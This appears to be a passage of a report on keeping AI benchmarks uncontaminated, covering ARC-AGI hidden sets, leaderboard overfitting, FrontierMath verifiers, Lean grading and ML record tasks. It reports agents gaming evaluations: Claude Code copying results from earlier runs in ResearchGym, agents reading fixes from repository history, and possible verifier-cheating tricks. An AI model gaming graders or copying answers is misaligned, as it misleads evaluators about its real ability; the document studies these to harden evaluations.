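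| Semi-private | 100 | The organizers, and companies whose models they test online | Puzzles spreading over the web. A company could still keep the ones it receives. |
| Private | 100 | The organizers only | Puzzles reaching the web or a model's provider |

To keep the private set secret, the organizers have contestants submit their whole program, which runs for up to 12 hours on a machine without internet access at Kaggle, the competition site. This set has the strongest protection, but it can't be used to test the leading commercial models, which most people want to know about, because their developers don't hand over the models themselves. The organizers added the semi-private set for those models in mid-2024.

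The organizers also used the public puzzles to check for overfitting (tuning a system too closely to particular puzzles), much as Epoch AI compares exposed and held-out FrontierMath problems. In 2024, they considered a score overfit if the public and semi-private results differed by more than 10 percentage points. One of the seven listed entries exceeded this limit, scoring 62.8 percent on the public set and 47.5 percent on the semi-private one. But the organizers suspected that the sets were not equally hard, which could account for part of such a gap. The rule is also unlikely to identify overfitting in weak models. Google's Gemini 1.5, for example, scored 8 percent on the public puzzles, so its score could not have dropped by 10 points.

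### Ten thousand scores on 100 puzzles

The organizers used the same 100 private puzzles in four competitions between 2020 and 2024 and told contestants their scores while each competition was still running, a flaw that secrecy could not fix. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that the organizers disclosed about 10,000 scores. This rough figure may be low, since the 2024 competition alone received 17,789 entries.

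A team can learn about hidden puzzles from its scores alone. Suppose it adds a routine for completing symmetrical patterns, and its score rises from 31 to 33. The hidden set probably contains at least two puzzles about symmetry, so the team writes more routines for symmetry. If a routine for counting objects changes nothing, the team drops it. After a few hundred such steps, the program may fit the 100 hidden puzzles better than it fits ARC puzzles in general, even if the team never cheats.

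Chollet and colleagues describe this as a risk and don't claim to have measured any inflation, but their results allow a rough check. The ARChitects, the team that won in 2024, had a system that scored 53.5 percent on the reused private set and 56.0 percent on the semi-private set, which Kaggle contestants had not been getting scores from. The 2020 winner scored 20 percent on the private set and 17 percent on the semi-private set. If the repeated scores had greatly inflated the winners' results, both systems should have done much worse on the semi-private set. But each set has only 100 puzzles, so a difference of 10 points could be chance, and a moderate amount of inflation could have gone unnoticed.

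The private set also had a weakness unrelated to leaks. Nearly half of its puzzles may have been solvable by brute force, without the kind of reasoning the benchmark was meant to measure. The best entry in 2020 solved 20 percent of the puzzles, but that year's entries combined solved 49 percent, mostly by trying huge numbers of simple programs.

### How much repeated scoring can distort

To see when repeated scoring is dangerous, suppose that contestants fix *k* submissions before they learn any scores, and the evaluator scores all of them on the same *n* test items. Each submission's measured score differs by chance from its true score, which is what it would get on an unlimited supply of similar items.

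Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard inequality. The probability that one measured score is off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²*n*). The probability that at least one of *k* scores is off by that much is at most *k* times as large. If the evaluator accepts a probability *d* of failure, setting 2*k*·exp(−2ε²*n*) equal to *d* and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2*k*/*d*) / (2*n*)).

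With probability at least 1 − *d*, all *k* measured scores are within ε of the true ones. For 10,000 submissions and *d* = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(400,000), or about 12.9. Then

*n* = 100: ε = √(12.9 / 200) ≈ 0.25

*n* = 10,000: ε = √(12.9 / 20,000) ≈ 0.025.

With 10,000 submissions, the formula guarantees only that each score is within 25 percentage points of its true value on 100 puzzles, or within 2.5 points on 10,000 items. The number of submissions matters much less than the number of items. On 100 puzzles, going from one submission to 10,000 widens the margin from 14 points to 25.

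The guarantee is deliberately cautious, but luck alone can inflate a score by an amount fairly close to the limit it sets. If 10,000 unrelated submissions all had a true score of 50 percent, the luckiest would score about 69 on a 100-item test. Real submissions are often near copies of one another, so luck raises the top score less.

The formula assumes that each submission is independent of the test items, so it fails once contestants use their scores to design the next submission. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and contestants submit lists of answers. A contestant can answer "no" to everything, then change one answer at a time to "yes" and see whether the score goes up or down. After doing this for every question, the contestant knows all 100 answers. The same method works on 10,000 questions with about 10,000 submissions if the evaluator reports exact scores. The final submission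 then scores 100 percent without any skill, although the formula for fixed submissions allowed an error of only 2.5 points.

Rounding the scores stops this trick, but Blum and Hardt describe another that survives moderate rounding. The attacker submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that scored at least 50 percent, and answers each question by majority vote among them. The kept lists are right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random submissions on 4,000 questions would produce a list scoring about 61 percent. If the submissions had been fixed in advance, the formula's bound on the error would have been less than 4 points. The attack inflates the score in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), whereas the error from luck among fixed submissions grows only in proportion to √((ln *k*)/*n*).

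Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels and computed leaderboard scores from only 4,000 of them. The attack strongly inflated the leaderboard score, but the final submission did no better than guessing on the other 8,000 labels.

ARC-AGI is mostly immune to this attack because each answer is a whole grid, and a random grid is almost never right. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove a related result for classification in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, showing that the worst possible inflation shrinks as the number of classes grows. For ARC puzzles, the more plausible leak is the slower one in the symmetry example, where scores guide a team's design choices, and no formula gives the size of that leak.

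### Why real competitions have held up better

In practice, contestants rarely overfit to score feedback as much as they could. During a competition, Kaggle scores submissions on one part of the hidden data and shows the results on a public leaderboard. It uses another part for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares the two sets of results in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and finds little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that the two scores mostly move together, although a few competitions have large gaps between them.

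Blum and Hardt's plausible explanation is that many contestants ignore small changes in score and use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest idea is clearly better than their previous best. Using it this way reveals little about the hidden data.

Their proposed remedy, the Ladder, enforces this habit by reporting a new score only if the submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old score. The worst-case error then grows very slowly with the number of submissions. On data from a real competition with 1,785 submissions, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary method, so contestants would have lost little.

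The Ladder needs a large test set, however, so it would not have protected a set of 100 puzzles. Its error limit is proportional to the cube root of ln(*kn*)/*n*, which is about half the scale for *k* = 10,000 submissions on *n* = 100 items. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) improves the limit somewhat with a randomized version. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the original Ladder that causes severe overfitting on small samples.

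The reassuring evidence from Kaggle may not apply to AI agents either, because it comes mostly from people, who get tired and make a limited number of submissions. An agent told to raise a score can request hundreds of scores in a day and react to every small change.

### Separate sets for interim and final scores

For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the organizers copied Kaggle's arrangement of two hidden sets. Every entry in the 2025 competition attempted 240 hidden puzzles, but the leaderboard showed only the score on the 120 semi-private ones. The other 120 determined the final ranking, and contestants learned those scores only after the competition closed.

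This works only if the two sets are about equally hard. The organizers tested candidate puzzles on more than 400 people and kept only those that at least two people had solved. They divided the puzzles so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. ARC-AGI-1's sets were not matched this way, so the score gaps between them are hard to interpret.

Chollet and colleagues predicted in their 2024 report that using two separate sets would eliminate the risk of overfitting to the private one. That is true the first time the organizers use the final set. If they reuse its puzzles in the next competition, contestants already know how their old programs scored on them, and information leaks again, though much more slowly. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that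 even reporting only scores gradually makes a secret test set less useful.

A second hidden set also leaves a small test imprecise. For one submission scored once on 120 puzzles, the formula still gives an ε of 0.12.

### Familiar puzzles that nobody has seen

Training on similar public puzzles can also prepare a model for a secret test. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a sign of this in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles reach language models as grids of numbers, each standing for a color. While solving one, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are the benchmark's usual colors, but the prompt had mentioned neither colors nor ARC-AGI.

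The model had almost certainly trained on ARC material. Its knowledge of the color scheme isn't evidence that it had seen the hidden puzzles, because the scheme is public, and knowing the colors doesn't solve a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues believe familiarity with the format raises models' scores, but they say they can't measure by how much or tell whether developers created that familiarity on purpose.

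Keeping a test set secret does not stop a developer from training a model on similar problems. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how this could work. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times could cover most of the kinds of rules that the hidden puzzles use. The hidden puzzles would still be new to the model, but solving them would require much less adaptation than the designers intended. Angulo and colleagues call this route "distributional".

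### A public set that gives less away

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, addresses this by making the hidden tasks unlike the public ones. Its tasks are small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The foundation published only 25 games, as a demonstration. It keeps 55 semi-private for testing commercial models and another 55 fully private for the competition. The public games are easier and lack many of the mechanics (the ways objects behave) found in the hidden ones. Training on thousands of imitations of the public games should therefore help less.

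The foundation excludes scores on the public games from its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100 percent on all of those games by replaying moves recorded from human players.

With this design, an evaluator can no longer look for overfitting by comparing public and hidden scores, because even a system that has not overfit is expected to show a large gap. The ARC-AGI-1 rule about 10-point differences would be meaningless here. ARC-AGI-2's matched sets make some kinds of overfitting easier to detect, while ARC-AGI-3 is designed to make them less useful. An evaluator with enough tasks could do both by keeping two matched hidden sets and publishing a third set that differs from them.

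### The same tasks under different conditions

Even when the public and hidden sets are matched, exposure may explain little of the difference between their scores. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that collects up to 29 candidate answers from three commercial models and uses further model calls to choose among them. The system scored 76.11 percent on the public evaluation set, which Land had used to tune it, and 72.9 percent on the semi-private set.

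Tuning on the public puzzles could explain the whole gap of about three points, but so could differences in how the tests were run. To protect the puzzles, the organizers ran the semi-private test in OpenAI's zero-data-retention mode, which disabled tool calls, so the models could no longer run and debug their code before answering. OpenAI's service was also unreliable during the test, and many calls failed. The gap could also be due to chance, since the difference between two scores on 120 puzzles has a standard error of nearly 6 points. Land concludes that the small gap suggests limited overfitting, which is reasonable, but the result is also compatible with no overfitting or with a fair amount.

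The result is also awkward for anyone who runs a secret test, because a measure that protected the puzzles changed the system being tested. The organizers could have separated the two effects by rerunning the public puzzles in the same restricted mode.

The harness can matter even more. This software connects a model to a test, passes it information and manages what it remembers between steps. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that on a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent by itself and 97.1 percent with a harness from researchers at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0 percent with or without the harness. The foundation takes this as evidence that a harness built around known games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, so at the benchmark's launch it ruled out special harnesses for official scores.

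A harness can also raise a score on hidden puzzles. For their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues tested an open-source harness from Poetiq that has a model refine its answers repeatedly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 percent on ARC-AGI-2 by itself and 54 percent with the harness, while the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. The model was the same, so the 23-point gain came from the harness and the extra computing it used.

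The lower score is better for comparing Gemini 3 Pro with other models that ran without a special harness, while the higher score may better show what a customer can achieve with additional software and a larger budget. But a reader who saw both scores labeled only "ARC-AGI-2, hidden puzzles" could easily think that one model was far ahead of another. A score from a private test set therefore needs a description of the harness, the tools and the data-retention mode, just as a public score does.

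### Hidden data in a machine learning task

An ML research task can have far more test items than ARC-AGI. In the image-classifier example, the evaluator could collect 10,000 new photographs and keep them on a separate server. If the agent's classifier is 80 percent accurate, its measured accuracy on those images has a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points. The agent would need a great many submissions to fit the hidden labels through repeated scoring, and the evaluator can limit how many it gets.

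It also helps to hide the test images themselves and have the agent submit a trained model instead of a list of labels. Cioppa and colleagues distinguish this private setup from the usual challenge, in which contestants have the test images but not the labels. An agent without the images can't change one answer at a time. It could still attempt the majority-vote attack by submitting models that assign labels at random, so the evaluator should also limit how many scores the agent receives.

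But 10,000 images measure precisely how well the agent did on one task, not how well it would do on the next. ResearchGym has five main tasks and AIRS-Bench has 20. Suppose an agent's scores on 20 tasks, each on a scale from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.3. Even if the evaluator measures each score perfectly, the standard error of the average is 0.3/√20, or about 0.07, and adding more images to each task can't reduce it.

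The small number of tasks also brings back the problem of ARC-AGI-1. Developers run an agent on the benchmark, look at the scores, change its instructions or tools, and run it again. They are fitting the agent to the set of tasks, so *n* is 20, not 10,000. Even if they had fixed 100 versions of the agent in advance, the formula would give an ε of about 0.46, almost half the scale. Reporting only the average rather than per-task scores would slow this leak, but it would also make the results less useful to honest developers.

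Hiding the test data also doesn't stop an agent from using a method it remembers. The hidden photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, so a network design recalled from a published paper will work on both. A high score is good evidence that the classifier works on new images, but not that the agent thought of the method.

To make recall less useful, the evaluator would have to hide the research problems themselves, as ARC-AGI-3 hides its mechanics. The benchmark might publish one image-classification task to show the interface and rules, while its private tasks cover quite different subjects, such as forecasting or reinforcement learning. Tuning an agent to the public task would then help less on the private ones. The agent could still use published work on those subjects, because research tasks can't avoid existing knowledge the way ARC's puzzles try to.

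A fully private test set is also hard to achieve, because agents that run on commercial models send the tasks to the model's provider as they work. For most agents people want to test, a semi-private set is the best protection available.

### Graders that agents can call

Researchers check their progress as they work, so an evaluator may want to let the agent request scores during the run. An agent that requests one every five minutes would receive 288 in 24 hours. If every score is computed on the same 1,000 images, the formula gives an ε of nearly 7 points for submissions fixed in advance. The error could be larger if the agent builds on its earlier scores, even if it only keeps whichever change happened to score best.

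The remedy is the same as in ARC-AGI-2. The evaluator divides the data before the run, for example like this (the sizes are invented).

| Data | Images | What the agent receives | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50,000 | Images and labels | Training, and the agent's own checks |
| Interim split | 2,000 | Up to 50 scores | Comparing promising versions |
| Final split | 10,000 | Nothing | The reported result |

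At the end of the run, the agent commits to one model, and the evaluator scores that model once on the final split. The formula gives an ε of 1.4 points for this score, regardless of how the agent used its 50 interim scores. If the model scored 84 percent on the interim split and scores 80 percent on the final one, the evaluator reports 80. The gap suggests that the agent chose the model partly because of a lucky interim score, much as *AIRA_2* describes agents being misled by lucky results on their own validation data. Using the final split keeps this luck out of the reported score, but it doesn't recover the hours the agent spent on a poor idea.

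The evaluator must not score every version on the final split and report the best one, because the final split would then become another interim split. Reporting only the best of ten complete runs has a similar effect. Developers can also leak information from one run to the next if they receive the final score each time and adjust the agent. An evaluator who expects many versions of an agent could reserve some whole tasks for final scoring and use the rest for development. Reserving ten of 20 tasks would raise the standard error in the earlier example from 0.07 to about 0.09.

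All of this assumes the agent can learn about the hidden data only through its scores. If it can open the file that holds the labels, limiting score feedback doesn't help, so the grader has to run on a machine the agent can't reach.

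## Setting problems that nobody has solved

An open problem has no complete published solution, so a model cannot have memorized one. The evaluator also has no answer key to protect, so they can publish the problem.

This works only if the problem is open, which can be hard to establish. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website cataloging 1,217 problems posed by Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that two mathematicians used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine of the problems and partial solutions to 11 more. AI tools soon helped move about 100 problems into the site's "solved" column, mostly by searching the literature. An evaluator should therefore have several models search for an existing solution before calling a problem open, much as First Proof screened its candidates. Even if they find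 none, published partial results may come close to a full solution.

Grading becomes the main difficulty when a problem has no known answer. Experts can read a proposed proof, but First Proof's grading showed that this is slow even when somebody has already solved the problem. Epoch AI has built two benchmarks that avoid this work: FrontierMath Open Problems, which requires a mathematical object that a program can test, and FrontierMath Erdős, which requires a proof that a program can check step by step.

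### Checking an object with a program

Some objects are very hard to find but easy to check. One of the Open Problems is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. A program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in about 150 million simple steps, which takes a computer seconds. But there are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, far too many to try.

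Epoch AI pays mathematicians to propose unsolved problems and writes a checking program, or verifier, for each one. Some problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number, which no program can test directly. In those cases, Epoch explains, the model submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on large numbers for which nobody has a construction. Success is strong evidence that the algorithm works for every whole number, but it isn't proof.

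*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang and Motwani, 2026) uses the same approach for HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems on which most leading models scored under 10 percent. Some problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians have only approximated, to many decimal places. The program accepts a formula if its value matches those decimals. A model could cheat by writing the decimals into its formula, so a language model screens the submissions. That screening brings back some of the uncertainty that automatic checking was meant to remove.

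Most open problems in mathematics call for a proof of a general statement, and only a small part of the field asks for objects that a program can check. A verifier also cannot show that no such object exists. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the share of Open Problems with no solution that the verifier could accept is very likely at least 10 percent and probably less than 40 percent. With 50 problems, as in July 2026, the highest possible score would be between 30 and 45. If a model fails on a problem, it may have lacked the ability, or the problem may have no solution that the verifier could accept.

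Verifiers are also hard to write for solutions that nobody has seen. Epoch tests the verifiers on easier variants with known solutions, but in July 2026 it removed two problems because their verifiers would not have detected correct solutions reliably enough. It later removed another problem because it was no longer confident that a small enough solution existed.

Even a perfect verifier can't show who solved a problem. In August 2026, Epoch AI (2026) provisionally credited AI with solving the Hadamard matrix problem, after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and Claude. A day earlier, it had credited humans with solving a problem about polynomials, because one of the authors said it was practically impossible to separate their reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch introduced the label "human + AI" for such cases.

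Epoch retires a problem once someone solves it, because later models could look up the published solution. Epoch therefore doesn't report a percentage score for each model. The benchmark can show that AI has solved a problem of a certain importance, but it is poorly suited to comparing two models.

An evaluator can share the verifier for an unsolved problem without giving away an answer. Epoch sells access to the verifiers, and as of July 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer. An answer key would have made OpenAI's scores suspect, but if OpenAI uses a verifier to test a million candidates, any valid object it finds is still a discovery. The main risk is that a model will find a flaw in the verifier by trial and error. A large enough search might also succeed with less mathematical insight than the problem's author expected.

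### Checking a proof in Lean

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from the 652 problems still open on his site. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, and required that a human solution merit a paper in a high-level journal. By his rough estimate, AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber. The benchmark uses Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step.

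For each conjecture, a model must prove either the statement or its negation. A false conjecture is therefore still a fair problem, unlike a request to find an object that doesn't exist. The only exceptions would be conjectures that can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's basic axioms.

The grader, a program called Comparator, is designed to guard against cheating. A model could try to redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, for example, or declare the result as an axiom. Comparator rebuilds the proof in an isolated environment, compares the statement and its definitions with a trusted copy, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. The evaluator must still check that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem, so Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that an AI system had translated for the benchmark. Epoch used existing translations for the other 50.

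Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. The model has no internet access but can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. In the first results, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The scores alone don't establish that GPT-6 Astra is better than any one of the others. If two equally able models solve two problems between them, the same model will solve both about half the time. But Epoch got much better evidence of a difference by running GPT-6 Astra on the conjectures again. On the two it had solved, it succeeded in all ten attempts, each for less than $300, whereas the other four models failed in all eight of theirs.

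The score also depends on the budget. With more attempts, larger budgets and some changes to the agent, GPT-6 Astra solved three more conjectures. All attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Adamczewski and Bloom keep the five solutions separate from the official score of 3 percent because developers could otherwise raise their scores by paying for more attempts.

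Requiring Lean probably makes the models look weaker than they are. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The prose version could cite an advanced theorem that the Lean version had to prove from the beginning. A model may therefore find a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean.

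Checking such a proof is much faster than writing it. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof, which he developed with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it within about a day. People take longer to understand such a proof. In December, International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that, according to the mathematician James Maynard, nobody yet fully understood it.

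| | FrontierMath Open Problems | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| What the model submits | An object or algorithm | A proof or disproof in Lean |
| Grader | A separate program for each problem | One proof checker for all problems |
| What a pass establishes | A valid object or, for some problems, strong numerical evidence | The exact statement in Lean, or its negation |
| Main reason a capable model may fail | The object may not exist | The proof may be too long to write in Lean |
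| After someone solves a problem | Epoch retires it | Epoch can leave it out when comparing newer models |

### How long an open problem stays open

Solutions to open problems become public, and later models can train on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of its 68 conjectures as solved by October 29, 2026, less than two months after the benchmark's launch. Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. None of the models Epoch had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June, so their scores were still valid.

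For newer models, Epoch can leave out any conjecture solved before the model's cutoff, but this changes the difficulty of the test. If it leaves out all 17 solved conjectures, the remaining 51 are ones that nobody, including GPT-6 Astra in its extra attempts, has solved. A newer model that solved two of the 51 would score about 4 percent, close to GPT-6 Astra's original 3 percent, even though GPT-6 Astra would score zero on the same set. To compare generations fairly, the evaluator has to score every model on the same remaining conjectures.

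### Records as open problems in machine learning

A natural machine learning equivalent of an unsolved problem is beating the best known result. Nobody can look up a program that beats the current record, but anyone can check a proposed one by running it. Agents occasionally succeed. Garikaparthi and colleagues had one run in which the agent scored above the published method.

Requiring an agent to beat a record also limits the benefit of recall. An agent that has memorized every published method for a task can match the record by copying the best one, but it has to add something new to exceed it. Giving partial credit for approaching the record removes this advantage, because an agent can earn all of that credit with a remembered method.

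A new record means more when people have tried hard to break the old one. Researchers may have worked for years on a famous dataset, while the best result on an obscure one may come from a single afternoon. FrontierMath Open Problems includes some mathematical records, and Epoch accepts only those that people have made serious efforts to break. Once someone breaks one, Epoch marks the problem as solved and does not make the new record an official target, because it has not yet withstood the same effort. An ML evaluator could apply the same rule.

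### How many repeat runs a record needs

Checking a record in ML means measuring a noisy quantity. Suppose the best known program for an image-classification task is 82.0 percent accurate, and an agent's program scores 82.4. Suppose also that either program's accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 points when the evaluator retrains it with different seeds (the numbers that set the random choices in training). Gains and noise of similar size are common.

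If the evaluator runs each program *n* times and compares the averages, the standard error of the difference is

SE = 0.3 × √(2/*n*).

With one run of each program, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is 0.42 points, slightly more than the agent's 0.4-point gain. If the two programs were equally good, the agent's would still score at least 0.4 points higher about one time in six.

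Public contests set a stricter standard. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible. The rules in *modded nanogpt* require enough runs to show, at *p* < 0.01, that the average error meets the target. To meet that standard here, a gain has to be at least 2.33 standard errors:

0.4 ≥ 2.33 × 0.3 × √(2/*n*), which gives *n* ≥ 6.1.

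So if the measured average gain is exactly 0.4 points, the evaluator needs at least seven runs of each program. The measured gain will often be smaller by chance, even if the program really is 0.4 points better, and then seven runs are not enough. The table shows how often a real gain of 0.4 points would pass.

| Runs of each program | Standard error | Chance that a real 0.4-point gain passes |
|---|---|---|
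| 1 | 0.42 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 24% |
| 7 | 0.16 | 57% |
| 12 | 0.12 | 83% |

Twelve runs of each program is a reasonable number to plan for, or slightly more if the evaluator has to estimate the noise from the same runs. If each run takes four GPU-hours, the check takes 96 GPU-hours. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs required.

The evaluator must not count the run in which the agent discovered its improvement. Suppose the agent tried ten programs exactly as good as the record, ran each once, and kept the best. On average, the winner would appear to beat the record by 0.46 points, or by about 1.2 points if the agent had tried 10,000 programs. The evaluator should therefore test the agent's program with new seeds after the agent has committed to it.

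The program that set the record also needs to be rerun. If its developers published the best of five runs, the published figure is probably about 0.35 points too high, and an agent could produce a better program and still appear to fall short of the record.

### What a confirmed gain leaves open

A confirmed gain is still weaker evidence than a proof in Lean, which establishes the whole statement and gives the same result whenever it is rechecked. Twelve runs show only that one program probably beats another on one dataset, at one model size and with one computing budget. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, warns that training a model with 124 million parameters, as in the speedrun, is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion.

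The gain may also come from tuning rather than a new idea. Suppose the agent tried 200 combinations of learning rate and training length, while the record's developers tried ten. The evaluator could give the old method 200 trials as well. If the old method then improved by 0.3 points, the agent's idea would account for only 0.1 points of the original 0.4-point gain. To confirm a gain that small with the same reliability, the evaluator would need about 190 runs of each program. Many evaluators couldn't do that many runs, so they would know that the agent had improved the result but not whether its idea had helped.

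Agents can also achieve a great deal by combining published techniques. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that worked for 104 hours to turn a raw language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, into one that follows instructions. They raised its average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, while the developer's own version scored 66.5. On a held-out set of similar tasks, the scores were 48.2 and 47.9. The paper attributes the result to "composing known methods" and fixing problems the agents found through their own measurements. This is useful engineering for only about $12,000, but it is not evidence that the agents can invent methods.

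Open mathematical problems have the same weakness. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a solution may combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known technique. They chose problems that had received much attention partly to make this less likely. In both fields, an expert has to judge how new the idea is. In ML, the gain itself may also be uncertain.

### Scores without a fixed ceiling

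A record task gives the evaluator more information than a pass-or-fail score. The four models that scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős may differ greatly in ability, but their scores don't reflect that. On a record task, one agent might fall 2 points short of the best known result and another 10 points short. That gap would distinguish them, although part of it could come from recall.

Some measures also have no known maximum. Anthropic asks its models to speed up code that trains an AI model, and reports average speed-ups of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. A benchmark that gave full marks for a tenfold speed-up would have stopped measuring improvement between those dates, but this one could still measure a 100-fold speed-up.

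The evaluator has to choose a scale that keeps this advantage. A threefold speed-up removes 67 percent of the running time, and a 52-fold speed-up removes 98 percent. If Anthropic had reported the percentage of time removed, its task would now look nearly saturated, and doubling the speed again would add only one percentage point.

The figures come from Anthropic, so they are weaker evidence than a result outsiders have reproduced. A speed-up also depends on how inefficient the original code was. If an expert could make it 20 times faster with standard techniques, most of the 52-fold gain might reflect good engineering rather than invention. The increase from 3 to 52 is more informative than either number alone, provided Anthropic kept the code, hardware and time limit the same.

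### When the records are public

Anyone can enter the nanoGPT speedrun, rerun a record and look for mistakes. But the winning code is published, so later models can train on it. The record was about 180 seconds in February 2025. By May 2026, it had fallen to 81.2 seconds, with three students contributing the last 0.6 seconds of improvement after dozens of failed experiments (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*).

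An agent trained in mid-2026 could easily beat the February 2025 record by remembering what people did next. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) is exposed to this problem because agents try to reproduce 19 past improvements that are already public. For each one, an agent receives the code for the previous record. The benchmark measures how well agents reproduce research, so it offers hints, but a high score from a recent model could partly reflect recall.

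Beating today's record is a safer test, but the result is still hard to interpret. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let agents work on a version of the speedrun where they could mainly change the optimizer (the rule for updating the model's weights during training) and related settings. They aimed to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached it in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The project's two agents together made about 10,000 runs, far more than most human contestants could afford.

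Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports a later test that gave 18 models the same kind of task without internet access. The starting program took 3,290 steps, and the human record was by then 2,600. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726, closing 81.7 percent of the gap, but a model could close much of that gap by recalling published entries. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run, and the winning ingredients all resembled existing ones.

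METR warns that, for this reason, agents' contributions to the speedrun are generally hard to interpret. Public records also leave out ideas that people and agents tried without success. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) says that reported AI improvements are difficult to compare with the human effort they would have taken.

An evaluator can reduce these problems by fixing the target on the day of the test and publishing every attempt, including the failures. It also helps to report separately how close the agent came to the best public record and how far it went beyond it, since only the second requires something that was not already public. The evaluator could also keep the winning code private until the next round of testing, though this would delay outside checks. In Parameter Golf, another public training contest, a new entry must beat the old record by at least 0.005 nats, a unit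 of prediction error, and show significance at *p* < 0.01, according to *record submissions*. The minimum margin prevents tiny gains from counting as new records.

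## Preventing agents from finding the answer during a long run

A task can pass every check at release and still be contaminated by the time someone runs it. Suppose an evaluator takes the code from an unpublished paper on training image classifiers, removes the paper's method, and asks agents to improve what remains. If the paper comes out three months later, a model trained before then won't have memorized the method, but an agent running on that model can find it with one search.

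Angulo and colleagues point out that a recent training cutoff does not stop an agent from finding the answer during a run, and a private test set is exposed as soon as a copy is reachable online. An agent may not need the internet, because evaluators sometimes leave the answer on the machine where it works.

### Answers left on the machine

Software projects usually keep their code in a repository, which stores every saved version. To make a bug-fixing task, an evaluator resets the files to the version just before the fix. If the stored history still contains the fix, an agent can display it with a single command. Angulo and colleagues cite evidence that agents score lower when evaluators block access to later versions, so some of the original scores probably came from copying.

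Answers can also remain in configuration files or in the container, the sealed-off software environment where the agent runs. In an ML research task, the withheld method might survive in a saved model, a table of results or a log from the original experiments. Searching the code for the method's name won't find all of these. It is safer to copy only the files the task needs into a new repository with no history.

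Some leaks appear only once a benchmark is in use, so checks at release can't catch them. In an early run on ResearchGym's time-series task, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could not generate some data it needed. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that it searched the disk, found folders from five earlier runs, and copied about six megabytes of results from them. The researchers fixed the problem before their final runs. Evaluators can prevent it by starting every run in a fresh container.

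### Answers found on the web

In June 2026, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* measured how often agents find test answers online. The main experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba that searches the web and reads pages before answering. It attempted 6,803 medical questions from six public benchmarks. The study distinguishes three levels of contamination and detects each differently.

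| Level | What the agent retrieves | How the researchers detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | Search results that point to the benchmark or to sites that host test questions | They matched web addresses against a list of patterns |
| Question context | A page with the question's wording or source passage, but not the answer | They measured the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question |
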